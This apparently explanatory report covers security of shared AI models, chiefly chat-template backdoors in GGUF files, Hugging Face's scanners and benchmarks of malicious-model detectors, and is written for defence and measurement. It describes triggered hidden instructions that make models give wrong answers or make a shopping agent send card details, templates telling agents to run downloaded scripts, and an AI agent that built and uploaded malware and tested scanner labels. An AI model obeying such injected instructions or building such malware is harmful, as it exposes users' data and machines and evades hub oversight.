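In 2024 a chat template could run arbitrary code on some users' computers because llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates without a sandbox, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024). Jinja2 lets a template fetch attributes of Python objects, so a template could reach a function that runs commands, much as a pickle can with `getattr`. BeyondMachines reports that researcher Patrick Peng demonstrated the attack with a model on Hugging Face, and that the flaw scored 9.7 out of 10 for severity.

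Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw by running templates in a sandbox, which limits the attributes and functions they can access. Programs written in C++ were less exposed to this kind of attack because their template engines don't run in Python. A scanner can still help users of old versions by flagging templates that access Python's internals, which a template doesn't need to format a conversation.

### Templates that only change the model's words

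A template can do harm without escaping the sandbox. Fogel and colleagues modified templates to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Without the phrase, the modified templates produced exactly the same text as the originals.

Researchers tested templates with hidden instructions, activated by a trigger phrase, on 18 models. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and barely changed without it. In another, a template targeted an AI agent buying goods on a mock shopping site. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual.

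A check for dangerous calls can't catch these templates because they don't make any. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that inserts its instruction by joining strings, which templates normally do. In the example above, somebody could replace "Answer briefly." with a harmful instruction without changing any of the template's operations. The damage comes later, when the model follows the instruction and a person or an agent acts on the output. Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded.

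Fogel and colleagues show that checking only for unsafe code cannot detect the attack. Their broader conclusion, that static code analysis cannot detect it, is too strong, because they also propose a static check of a template's structure and wording that would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation.

### The Malspark scan

On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for attacks of this kind. Düzgün reports that it found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

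*Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), from the Japanese site Local Model Watch, describes how Malspark scanned 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights. To avoid downloading all of this, Malspark requested only the header and the end of each file. It parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual review then removed security tests and research samples, which left the five malicious models, or about one in every 45,000 GGUF repositories. That figure is a minimum, because the scan and the review may have missed some malicious files.

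#### Two campaigns

An account named Mir2k uploaded two of the models on November 22 and 24. Both were "uncensored" models, modified to refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows trojan after its last tensor. One copy of the trojan was followed by about half a megabyte of filler, and the other was compressed, so a scanner that looked for a recognisable program in the last few kilobytes would have missed both. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

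The templates were clean at first. On November 26, Mir2k replaced them with versions that included an instruction to begin every reply with a command. If a user ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. A scan of only the templates on the day of the upload would have found nothing wrong, so a hub has to rescan a file whenever it changes.

The second account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small model. When the user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download a script and run it. The script could run only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

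Loading the files did not trigger either attack, so a dynamic analysis tool would have detected nothing unless it also chatted with the model and acted on the reply. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

#### Who has confirmed the findings

*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) provides the best outside check. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on November 29 from Ollama, another service for sharing models. Its hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, matched the one Malspark had published for the malicious file. The match shows that the files were identical, but not that Malspark had analysed them correctly.

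Cornelißen also found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the site disabled them for breaching its content policy. Local Model Watch still labelled the report unconfirmed on November 29 because Hugging Face had not made an official statement. The files were probably malicious, given that Hugging Face disabled the repositories, but Malspark is the only source for the description of the trojan and the total of five.

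The number of victims is unknown. Düzgün mentions more than 2,400 in the title but acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Also, some users downloaded Mir2k's models before the templates changed, so their copies contained the trojan but not the instruction that led to it.

### What a structural checker can verify

A checker can verify some properties of a GGUF file by arithmetic, without a blocklist or knowledge of earlier attacks.

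| Property | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Lengths and counts fit inside the file | Compare each one with the number of bytes left |
| Every tensor is in an allowed position | Check its offset against the alignment, and its end against the file length |
| The padding is empty | Check that every byte is zero |
| Nothing follows the last tensor | Compare the end of the last tensor, plus padding, with the file length |

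The last calculation would have exposed both of Mir2k's files from the day they were uploaded, whether or not the trojan was compressed. It uses only the header, the metadata, the tensor table and the file's length, so a hub could run it in moments on a file of any size.

Malspark demonstrated other hiding places in its lab. One test file declared a very large alignment, which created megabytes of padding that could hold hidden data. Another had a ZIP archive attached to its end. The calculations in the table detect both.

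Data hidden among the weights is harder to find. Some quantized formats store weights in blocks, each containing small integers and a scale that multiplies them. If the scale is zero, every weight in the block is zero, so an attacker can replace the integers with other data. A checker can look for such blocks, but only by reading all the weights. Düzgün also cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the lowest bits of ordinary weights. A structural checker can't detect this because the file still follows the format's rules.

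Unclaimed bytes are not necessarily malicious, but a model doesn't need them, so a loader or hub could reject any file that contains them. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, instead rebuilds the file without them and leaves the weights unchanged, so nobody has to decide what the bytes were for. The rebuilt file has a different hash, so users can't check it against a hash published for the original.

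### Guessing what a template is for

A checker can confirm that a template is valid Jinja2, but it cannot reliably determine whether the template's instructions are malicious. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing each template with the one the model's developer published. This would reveal an added instruction, but it would also flag templates that many companies edit for good reasons, such as adding safety rules.

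They also propose looking for templates that check the user's message for particular words and then add a system instruction containing a web address or a claim of special authority. This should match fewer harmless templates, but an attacker who knows the rule can evade it by encoding the words or spreading the logic across the template. Mir2k's templates added their instruction to every conversation, so a rule that required a trigger phrase would have missed them.

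An allowlist of whole templates may be more practical. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face, few enough for a small team to read. A hub could approve the templates it had reviewed and hold new ones for inspection. Reviewers would have to keep up with new models and customised templates, and they could miss a well-disguised instruction. A language model could help sort the templates awaiting review, though prompt injection would be a risk, as it is for DITTO.

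Users of llama.cpp and Ollama can also override the embedded template with their own, such as a reviewed copy from the model's original developer. That would have stopped both campaigns, because Mir2k's trojan and timdedid's script each relied on the embedded template to get someone or something to run them.

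## How model hubs scan uploads and warn users

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) compared five model hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* and found comprehensive automatic scanning only on Hugging Face. Thousands of new models arrive there every day, too many for staff to inspect by hand, so users depend on what the scanners find and how the site displays it. However, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five malicious GGUF models that Malspark found on Hugging Face.

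### From upload to label

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder with a history of changes. Each saved change, called a commit, starts a new round of scans.

| Scanner | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file, for known malware | Each commit |
| Hugging Face's version of picklescan | Imports in pickle files | Each commit |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Pickle, Keras and other model formats | Each commit |
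| JFrog's scanner | Model files, including code inside them | Each commit |
| VirusTotal | Whether its database has a verdict on the file | When someone opens the page |

Cisco provides Hugging Face with an updated engine for ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Hugging Face acknowledges that ClamAV doesn't detect pickle attacks, so it also extracts the imports from each pickle. According to Protect AI, the site did not scan other popular model formats before it added Protect AI's Guardian scanner. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that Guardian had examined 4.47 million model versions by April 2025.

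JFrog's scanner is meant to reduce false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner parses the code and looks for harmful uses. It still flagged the harmless Lambda layers in Digregorio and colleagues' Keras test.

Hugging Face began using VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines, in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). When someone opens a repository, Hugging Face compares each file's hash with VirusTotal's database and displays any verdict it finds. Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so this lookup recognises only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already analysed and misses newly built malware.

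### What the site shows, and what it blocks

Hugging Face gives each scanned file a badge. According to its *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge may be waiting for a scan or in the middle of one, or its scan may have failed, and visitors can't tell which. If any file in a repository is unsafe, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file.

The warning doesn't prevent downloads. Qin and colleagues found a model labeled "unsafe" that had about 600,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face does remove models after investigating them, and according to CyberScoop, it quickly took down the nullifAI models after ReversingLabs reported them. The label appears automatically, but removal may have to wait for someone to investigate.

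Many users never see the label. Trail of Bits describes it as a little tag for people browsing the site, but a developer can load a model by naming it in a Python program, without opening its page. A company could use Hugging Face's Python library to check a repository's security status before each download, but the library returns the status only when a program requests it.

### The mixed list

Like the open-source version, Hugging Face's picklescan combines a blocklist with an allowlist. The site displays a pickle's imports next to the file, without their arguments, and highlights any that look suspicious.

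Displaying unknown imports lets Hugging Face warn about functions that nobody has put on a blocklist. Pradhan and colleagues tested this by uploading examples of their three ShadowPickle attacks. Two of the attacks import unfamiliar functions, and picklescan marked both as suspicious, while the site's other four scanners flagged neither. The third relies on a replaced standard module, and all five scanners passed it.

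The open-source picklescan detected none of the 3,000 malicious models in the same study, probably because it does not count suspicious imports. Hugging Face seems to do better because it shows these imports to users.

However, many harmless models also have unfamiliar imports. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan results for 10,125 files from popular repositories less than about a year old. The files all had extensions that suggested they might contain pickles.

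| Hugging Face's result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 57.7% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 29.6% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 1,266 | 12.5% |

All 21 "unsafe" files were harmless, as described earlier. Qin and colleagues did not inspect the "safe" and "caution" groups in the same way, so the table doesn't show how often those labels are wrong.

Of the 1,266 files without a result, 580 did not need pickle to load, one was inaccessible, and the other 685 contained pickles. Those 685 made up about 7% of the pickle-based files in the study, and one of them, from IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month. A file can therefore lack a label for longer than the first few minutes after an upload.

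### Can users act on a label?

Users can't easily avoid every file with the "caution" label, because it is on about a third of the pickle files that Hugging Face has scanned, including an NVIDIA model with 1.5 million downloads a month. Ignoring the label is also risky, because it was the only warning the site gave for two of Pradhan and colleagues' attacks.

Hugging Face tells users that they are responsible for checking files and that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. Liu and colleagues' objection to picklescan's "suspicious" label also applies here, because most users don't know enough about security to judge the imports.

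Scanners can also disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when Xray, JFrog's own scanner, does not, and vice versa. A user who sees one warning among several clean results has no obvious way to tell which scanner is right, but can still look for a Safetensors copy of the model or keep PyTorch's restricted loader on.

Researchers don't appear to have tested how people respond to these labels. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, few people worried about a Keras model once safe mode was on, which suggests that a reassuring message can have a strong effect. The survey doesn't show whether people heed a warning, particularly one they see on a third of files.

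Hugging Face could make "caution" more informative by comparing a model's imports with those of other models made with the same library. An import that thousands of YOLO models share deserves less attention than one that appears in a single file. The site already collects the data needed for this comparison. Attackers could still use a dangerous function that harmless models also use, but they would have fewer to choose from.

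Hugging Face also advises people to load models from users they trust and to rely on signed commits. A signature identifies who made a change but doesn't show that the change is safe. Popularity is an even weaker guide to safety. The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* describes a fake OpenAI repository that gained 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours in May 2026. Researchers believe that automated accounts inflated both numbers. Windows users who followed the repository's instructions ran a setup script that infected their computers, so the attack did not depend on the model file.

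### Code that comes with the model

Besides setup scripts, a model repository can contain Python files that define parts of the model, such as a new way of handling word order. Developers supply these files when standard libraries don't support those parts. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, can download and run the files automatically. It is supposed to do so only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true.

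The Python files then run with all the user's permissions. Storing the weights in Safetensors, which contains nothing executable, does not protect against this, because the attack can be in the Python files.

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories that contained custom code for loading a model:

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) |
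| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) |

Researchers ran ClamAV, picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on repositories they had collected. None of the four tools flagged any of the code that could run during loading. This is weak evidence that the code was safe, because these tools mainly look for malicious content in model files and don't analyse a repository's Python code.

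General tools for checking Python code produced warnings, but few that would help someone choose a model. Bandit, which looks for insecure programming, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, which programmers use for routine checks. YARA, which searches for patterns found in known malware, matched 7.0% of the repositories, but 83% of those matches were for a 3D graphics format. If a hub displayed these results, its users would soon learn to ignore them. Taint analysis like MalHug's, which is used on code inside pickles, seems a better fit because it looks for harmful combinations of operations.

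#### Misunderstanding the option

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions and code changes about `trust_remote_code` or PyTorch Hub's equivalent. Some developers thought that the option only let the library read a model's metadata, but it also lets the library run the repository's code. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository. People who post about an option are probably more confused by it than most, so the study doesn't show how common these mistakes are. They are serious because a developer who makes them may turn the option on without realising that it runs a stranger's code.

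The option's name may contribute to the problem, because "trust" describes an attitude towards the author and doesn't tell users that the option executes code. A name such as `run_repository_code` would be harder to misread.

#### When the option fails

*Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious model run code even when `trust_remote_code` was false.

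Researchers found similar flaws in diffusers, another Hugging Face library, which has about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. In one case, the loader accepted a file that the check had not looked for. In another, an attacker could change the repository's configuration during the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the load.

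Zafran, the company that found the flaws, traced them all to this separation. The flaws resemble parser differentials, except that the check and the loader belong to the same library. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0, released on May 1, 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

### The agent that attacked itself

On November 24, 2026, JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, about an AI agent that had uploaded malicious repositories to Hugging Face that day. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings in detail.

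The agent's first model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, claimed to be a version of Meta's Llama but contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The agent had put the attack in three places:

- Python files that Transformers would run if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`
- two malicious pickles, one of them in PyTorch's older format
- a chat template that tried to escape from its sandbox

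Current software blocks two of these routes by default. PyTorch 2.6 and later reject the pickles, and Transformers runs chat templates in a sandbox that stops the escape. The Python files were more dangerous because they could run whenever the `trust_remote_code` option was on, and many users turn it on to make harmless models work.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. It sent the agent's OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks to a Hugging Face repository, where JFrog found them. Apart from this leak, Hugging Face was a good place to send stolen data, because a company that uses the site's models probably lets its servers connect there. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

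The agent then made nine malformed repositories to test how another part of the loading process behaved. Five hours after the first model, it published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights. The attack was entirely in the Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, including two meant to receive stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

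A hub could have flagged the second model without analysing its code. A repository for a model with 7 billion parameters should contain several gigabytes of weights or refer to another repository that does. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency on their users' computers. One of the most popular contained no neural network, so the same check might have caught it. An attacker can defeat the check by including a real model, but it is easy to run and should rarely flag a finished model.

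The agent's mistake made this campaign easy to investigate, but future attackers may not repeat it. An agent can use the site's labels to improve its attack if it can publish a model, see whether a warning appears and try again within hours. Hugging Face can't easily hide the labels from attackers because users need to see them.

### Other hubs

Users of other hubs get less help. The table combines results from two studies. Siddiq and colleagues reviewed the hubs' documentation and code as they stood in October 2025, and Pradhan and colleagues later uploaded malicious test models.

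| Hub | Scanning of model files | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCSG | Has a scanner, but it did not scan the test models | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | None found | Warning about custom code after download |
| GitHub | No scanner for models | Not covered |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented | Asks users to confirm that they trust a repository |
| OpenMMLab | None documented | Maintainers review each contribution |

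The two studies differ on OpenCSG. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented malware scanning, while Pradhan and colleagues report that the hub uses a scanner called Gentel. OpenCSG may have added the scanner between the studies or left it undocumented. In either case, the test models remained unscanned.

OpenMMLab's human reviewers can catch a malicious Python file that a pickle scanner would ignore. Reviewing by hand is practical there because the hub is small, with only 16 repositories in the study. GitHub has no model scanner, which is less surprising because it is mainly a site for sharing source code, but people also distribute models through it.

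Kaggle, Google's data science site, is harder to assess. Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning on TensorFlow Hub, whose models Google moved to Kaggle, but that doesn't establish what Kaggle does with uploads now.

Models also move between hubs. Siddiq and colleagues note that OpenCSG added a way to copy repositories in bulk from other sites, and that thousands of repositories arrived in 2024. A copy made before Hugging Face disables a malicious model can remain online elsewhere, without the labels that Hugging Face attached to the original.

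## Measuring how often scanners are wrong

Published results for the same scanner can differ widely. Fickling caught 2 of 84 malicious files in one test and all 3,000 in another. Much of the difference comes from how the testers chose their files and how they counted scans that failed.

### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

A test runs a scanner on files that the testers have already labelled malicious or harmless. Three figures describe the outcome:

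```
recall              = malicious files flagged / all malicious files
precision           = malicious files flagged / all files flagged
false positive rate = harmless files flagged  / all harmless files
```

In a test by Ali and Case on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, picklescan flagged 79 of the malicious files and 16 of the harmless ones. Its recall (one minus the false negative rate) was 79/84, or 94%; its precision was 79/95, or 83%; and its false positive rate was 16/252, or 6.3%.

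Precision depends on the mix of files as well as on the scanner. Adding another 252 harmless files of the same kind would have increased picklescan's false alarms to about 32 and lowered its precision to 71%, without changing the other two figures. In the same test, a dynamic tool called DynaHug flagged all 336 files, apparently because it had been trained only on text-generation models and classified all other models as unusual. Its recall was therefore perfect, but its precision was 25%, the share of malicious files in the collection.

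### How a crash disappears from the figures

Scanning coverage is the share of files for which a scanner finishes and gives a verdict. Qin and colleagues report coverage separately and calculate error rates only from the files that a scanner could open. This separates wrong verdicts from failed scans, but anyone who reads only the error rates will miss the failed scans.

The benchmark had 92 malicious and 959 harmless files. The published rates imply that ModelScan opened 83 of the malicious files and passed 7 of those as safe. It could not open the other 9 malicious files or 209 of the harmless ones. Its error rates depend heavily on how those unopened files are counted.

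| Treatment of files that ModelScan could not open | Malicious files missed | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the count | 7 of 83 (8.4%) | 37 of 750 (4.9%) |
| Let them pass | 16 of 92 (17.4%) | 37 of 959 (3.9%) |
| Reject them | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 246 of 959 (25.7%) |

Only the last two rows describe something a user can do. picklescan's published false negative rate of 0% has the same weakness, because picklescan could not open the seven malicious files in unusual containers.

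Dynamic tools can lose files this way too. Digregorio and colleagues collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face to test RE-MOAT, their dynamic tool. They excluded about 12% because the files needed libraries that the researchers had not installed. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974, and the researchers confirmed that all 23 were malicious, so none was a false alarm. But an attacker can make a file depend on an obscure library, so the excluded files may not resemble the rest.

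### How ModelShield works

ModelShield, Ali and Case's dynamic analysis tool, loads a model in isolation and records the system calls made during loading. These are requests from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Loading one PyTorch model can produce thousands of them, mostly from PyTorch and other libraries, so the main difficulty is telling which calls the model file caused.

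ModelShield replaces each framework's loading functions with wrappers. Just before `torch.load` starts, its wrapper writes a label for that load into a table shared with the operating system's core. The table links the label to the thread (a single line of execution) that will carry out the load. Whenever that thread makes a system call, a small monitoring program looks up the label and attaches it to the record of the call. Any thread or program that this thread starts also inherits a label, so ModelShield can trace a command launched by a pickle back to the model, even through several intermediate programs.

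After loading the model, ModelShield generates a suitable input, such as a random image, and runs the model on it to catch attacks like TensorAbuse.

ModelShield then compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. The pattern for stealing a login key looks roughly like this:

```
open a private key file
read from that file
connect to an outside address
send a similar amount of data over that connection
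```

The last step allows for text encodings, which can enlarge the data by a third or double it. Ali and Case generally require a harmful step after a program reads a sensitive file, since frameworks sometimes read such files for legitimate reasons.

These patterns amount to a blocklist of behaviour, so they can have gaps. To look for them, Ali and Case gave the language model GPT-5.5 the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one malicious model that ran a system command, and Ali and Case added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, including a confident one about routine file lookups.

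RE-MOAT instead uses an allowlist of actions that a framework normally performs while loading or running a model, and flags anything else. The list needs only 27 distinct entries to cover loading and prediction in PyTorch and Keras, and prediction in TensorFlow, because models in the same framework interact with the computer in much the same way.

ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and 0.07 for picklescan. One copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day.

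### Results on 336 files

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled to test PickleBall.

| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | 5 | 16 | 94% | 83% |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 89% | 82% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 98% | 47% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 2% | 1% |
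| PickleBall | 0 | 51 | 100% | 62% |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 56% | 100% |

picklescan and ModelScan flagged the same 16 harmless models, and `getattr` was the cause. ModelAudit's false alarms had several causes. It mistook ordinary dictionaries of weights for signs of a known flaw, for instance, and misread parameter names in TorchScript files as dangerous built-in functions. These look like faults in particular rules, which the developers could correct without giving up much detection.

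ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 files, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A tool that wrongly flags 1.2% of such files would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 252.

### The 37 files that ModelShield missed

ModelShield had the second-lowest recall in the table, but many of the files it missed did nothing harmful.

| What happened | Files |
|---|---|
| The file only printed a message | 16 |
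| The file only wrote to a harmless location | 4 |
| The file ran but did nothing else that ModelShield treats as malicious | 3 |
| The file needed a package that the testers had not installed | 5 |
| The attack worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The attack failed because of an error or a missing file | 4 |
| The file contained no attack and had the wrong label | 1 |

Ali and Case point out that ModelShield did not record a malicious pattern and then fail to flag it in any of these cases. This helps diagnose the tool but does little to reassure users, because the four Windows attacks would have worked on a Windows computer. ModelShield caught the five files with missing packages once the testers had installed those packages, but an attacker could deliberately choose an uncommon package.

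Excluding the mislabelled file and the 27 that either failed or did nothing that ModelShield treats as malicious leaves 56 files. ModelShield caught 47 of the 56 (84%), or 52 (93%) with the extra packages. These rates are a fairer estimate of how well it detects harmful behaviour on the computers it supports.

Whether the files that only print a message count as misses depends on the definition of malicious, as it does for the demonstration files that one version of DITTO passed. Because a dynamic tool observes only one run, it also cannot distinguish a file that always prints a message from one that prints it during the test and steals passwords later.

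### The scan of 145,000 uploads

Ali and Case scanned models uploaded in spring 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. The table gives the static scanners' totals for those 41, across all file types.

| Scanner | Caught (of 41) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| picklescan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
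| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

Hugging Face's own malware scanning did worse than any of these. At the time of the study, it had flagged six of the models and some of the files in a seventh. Ali and Case don't explain whether a "caution" label counted as a flag, so users may have seen a warning on other models.

The blocklists did badly, but the 41 models are an unusual sample of attacks. At least 24 have "bypass" in their names, and several names mention ModelScan or picklescan. One account uploaded nine of the models. Most seem to be demonstrations by people trying to defeat these scanners, so low recall was almost guaranteed. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and Hugging Face had flagged one of those. Thirty-five of the 41 had no downloads when ModelShield found them.

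ModelShield's recall on the 41 is necessarily 100%, because ModelShield selected them. To check for misses, Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners raised 565 flags in total, and manual inspection confirmed only eight malicious models. ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before the attack could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it.

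If ModelShield caught five in every eight malicious models across the whole scan, the true number would be about 66. Eight files are far too few to rely on that estimate, but they show that 41 is a minimum.

The scanning continued until August 19 and covered another 224,164 Hugging Face models. ModelShield found 105 of them malicious, and Ali and Case classed two of those as real-world malware.

### Why studies disagree

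Four studies tested Fickling on pickle files and got very different results. The first three in the table used largely the same malicious files.

| Study | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 80 of 80 | 96 of 254 |
| Qin and colleagues | 98.8% of those scanned | 99.5% of those scanned |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |

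Ali and Case blame the 82 misses on crashes and on Fickling's inability to open PyTorch archives. This explanation must be incomplete, because Qin and colleagues scanned 98.9% of a collection that included most of these files. The results may differ because the teams called Fickling in different ways. It can examine a file by itself or check a pickle after a framework has unpacked it. Fickling also flagged every harmless model in Ali and Case's test, which is strange because many of those were presumably PyTorch archives too. Perhaps they counted a failed scan as an error for malicious and harmless models alike. Catching 2 of 84 is therefore poor evidence of how well Fickling judges a pickle that it can read, particularly as it caught 33 of the 41 uploads in the same study.

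ModelScan's results are much more consistent. It missed nine malicious files and flagged 16 harmless ones both in the tests by Kellas and colleagues and in those by Ali and Case.

#### What counts as a warning

picklescan's false positive rate was 6.3% in Ali and Case's test and 28.7% in Qin and colleagues'. Part of the gap comes from the choice of files, because Qin and colleagues included 21 harmless models precisely because Hugging Face had labelled them "unsafe".

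But picklescan's results differ even on the harmless files that the two studies shared. Qin and colleagues' totals imply that picklescan flagged about 95 of them, while Ali and Case counted 16, probably because Qin and colleagues treated picklescan's "suspicious" label as a warning and Ali and Case didn't. PyTorch's restricted unpickler also rejected 95 of these models in Kellas and colleagues' test. Both counts are defensible, since the lower one applies to a company that checks only picklescan's exit code and the higher one to a user who takes every warning seriously.

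#### What counts as malicious

Three teams independently found that one of the 84 files labeled malicious, a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, contained no attack. PickleBall, PyTorch's unpickler and Fickling all rejected it because it used modules outside their lists of allowed modules, so under the original label these false positives counted as correct detections.

Digregorio and colleagues scored several tools under two definitions of a malicious file. They first removed three attacks that worked only on Windows and corrected the sentiment model's label. Under the stricter definition, they also relabelled 21 other files as harmless, 18 of which only printed a message or did something similar.

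| Tool | Missed, original definition | Missed, stricter definition | False alarms, original definition | False alarms, stricter definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 of 80 | 5 of 59 | 16 of 254 | 35 of 275 |
| ModelTracer | 38 of 80 | 17 of 59 | 1 of 254 | 1 of 275 |
| RE-MOAT | 21 of 80 | 0 of 59 | 0 of 254 | 0 of 275 |

The tools behaved identically in both cases, but ModelScan's false positive rate doubled and RE-MOAT went from missing a quarter of the malicious files to missing none. The stricter definition favors the researchers' own tool, but they published both sets of results and gave a reason for every change.

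#### Synthetic attacks

Researchers often build malicious files by adding an attack to a harmless model, because genuine examples are scarce. A collection made this way can look more varied than it is. Pradhan and colleagues' 3,000 ShadowPickle files came from three kinds of attack, with 20 versions of each. A scanner will probably catch all 1,000 files of one kind if it recognises the import they use, and will miss them all if it doesn't. picklescan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000. This shows three gaps in their lists, but doesn't establish that their recall is zero against attacks in general.

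### ModelTracer's 84% false alarms

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) introduced ModelTracer, an earlier dynamic tool. ModelTracer loads a model in an isolated environment, records Python function calls and system calls, and checks for a few suspicious actions, such as opening a network connection or starting a program.

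In a study of 12,973 model files from Hugging Face, ModelTracer flagged 86. The researchers inspected these and found that 14 were malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a connection that gave somebody else control of the computer, three opened a web browser, and two ran trivial commands. The remaining 72 flags, 84% of the total, were false positives.

ModelTracer's 84% is the share of its alarms that were false, so its precision is 16%. The same result gives a false positive rate of about 0.6% (72 of 12,959 harmless files), assuming that ModelTracer missed nothing. Comparing the 84% with picklescan's 6.3% would wrongly make ModelTracer look worse than picklescan.

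All 72 false alarms occurred because the files opened a network connection point on the local computer and closed it immediately, probably to test whether networking worked. ModelTracer flagged the call that opens it without checking where the connection led or whether the model had caused it. ModelShield's labels and multi-step patterns address this weakness.

Casey and colleagues also inspected a random sample of 383 models, found nothing malicious and concluded that ModelTracer had missed no attacks. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because finding none in 383 is consistent with a malicious rate of up to about 0.8%. At that upper limit, ModelTracer would have passed roughly 100 malicious files. Kellas and colleagues later tested ModelTracer on 84 malicious files, and it missed 40.

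The same study reports that Hugging Face's scanner failed to flag 62% of files in unsafe formats. The figure counts any unflagged file whose format could carry an attack, and nearly all of those files were harmless. It reflects which formats the scanner covered in 2024 rather than how many attacks it missed.

### The vendors' own figures

The same questions apply to figures from companies that sell scanners. Protect AI's April 2025 count of 4.47 million scanned model versions is self-reported and measures only how much its scanner processed. To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many malicious files the scanner passed and how many harmless ones it flagged. Trail of Bits' test of Fickling's load-time allowlist, described earlier, comes closer to a proper measurement because it covers both malicious and clean files.

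If a vendor such as JFrog gives a percentage reduction in false alarms, it should also give the original number of alarms and the number of attacks missed, since a scanner that flagged nothing would reduce false alarms by 100%.

Outsiders can't easily run large tests of the commercial scanners on Hugging Face. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded only a few examples because publishing thousands of malicious models would have put users at risk and might have led the site to ban the researchers.

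### What the error rates mean for a hub

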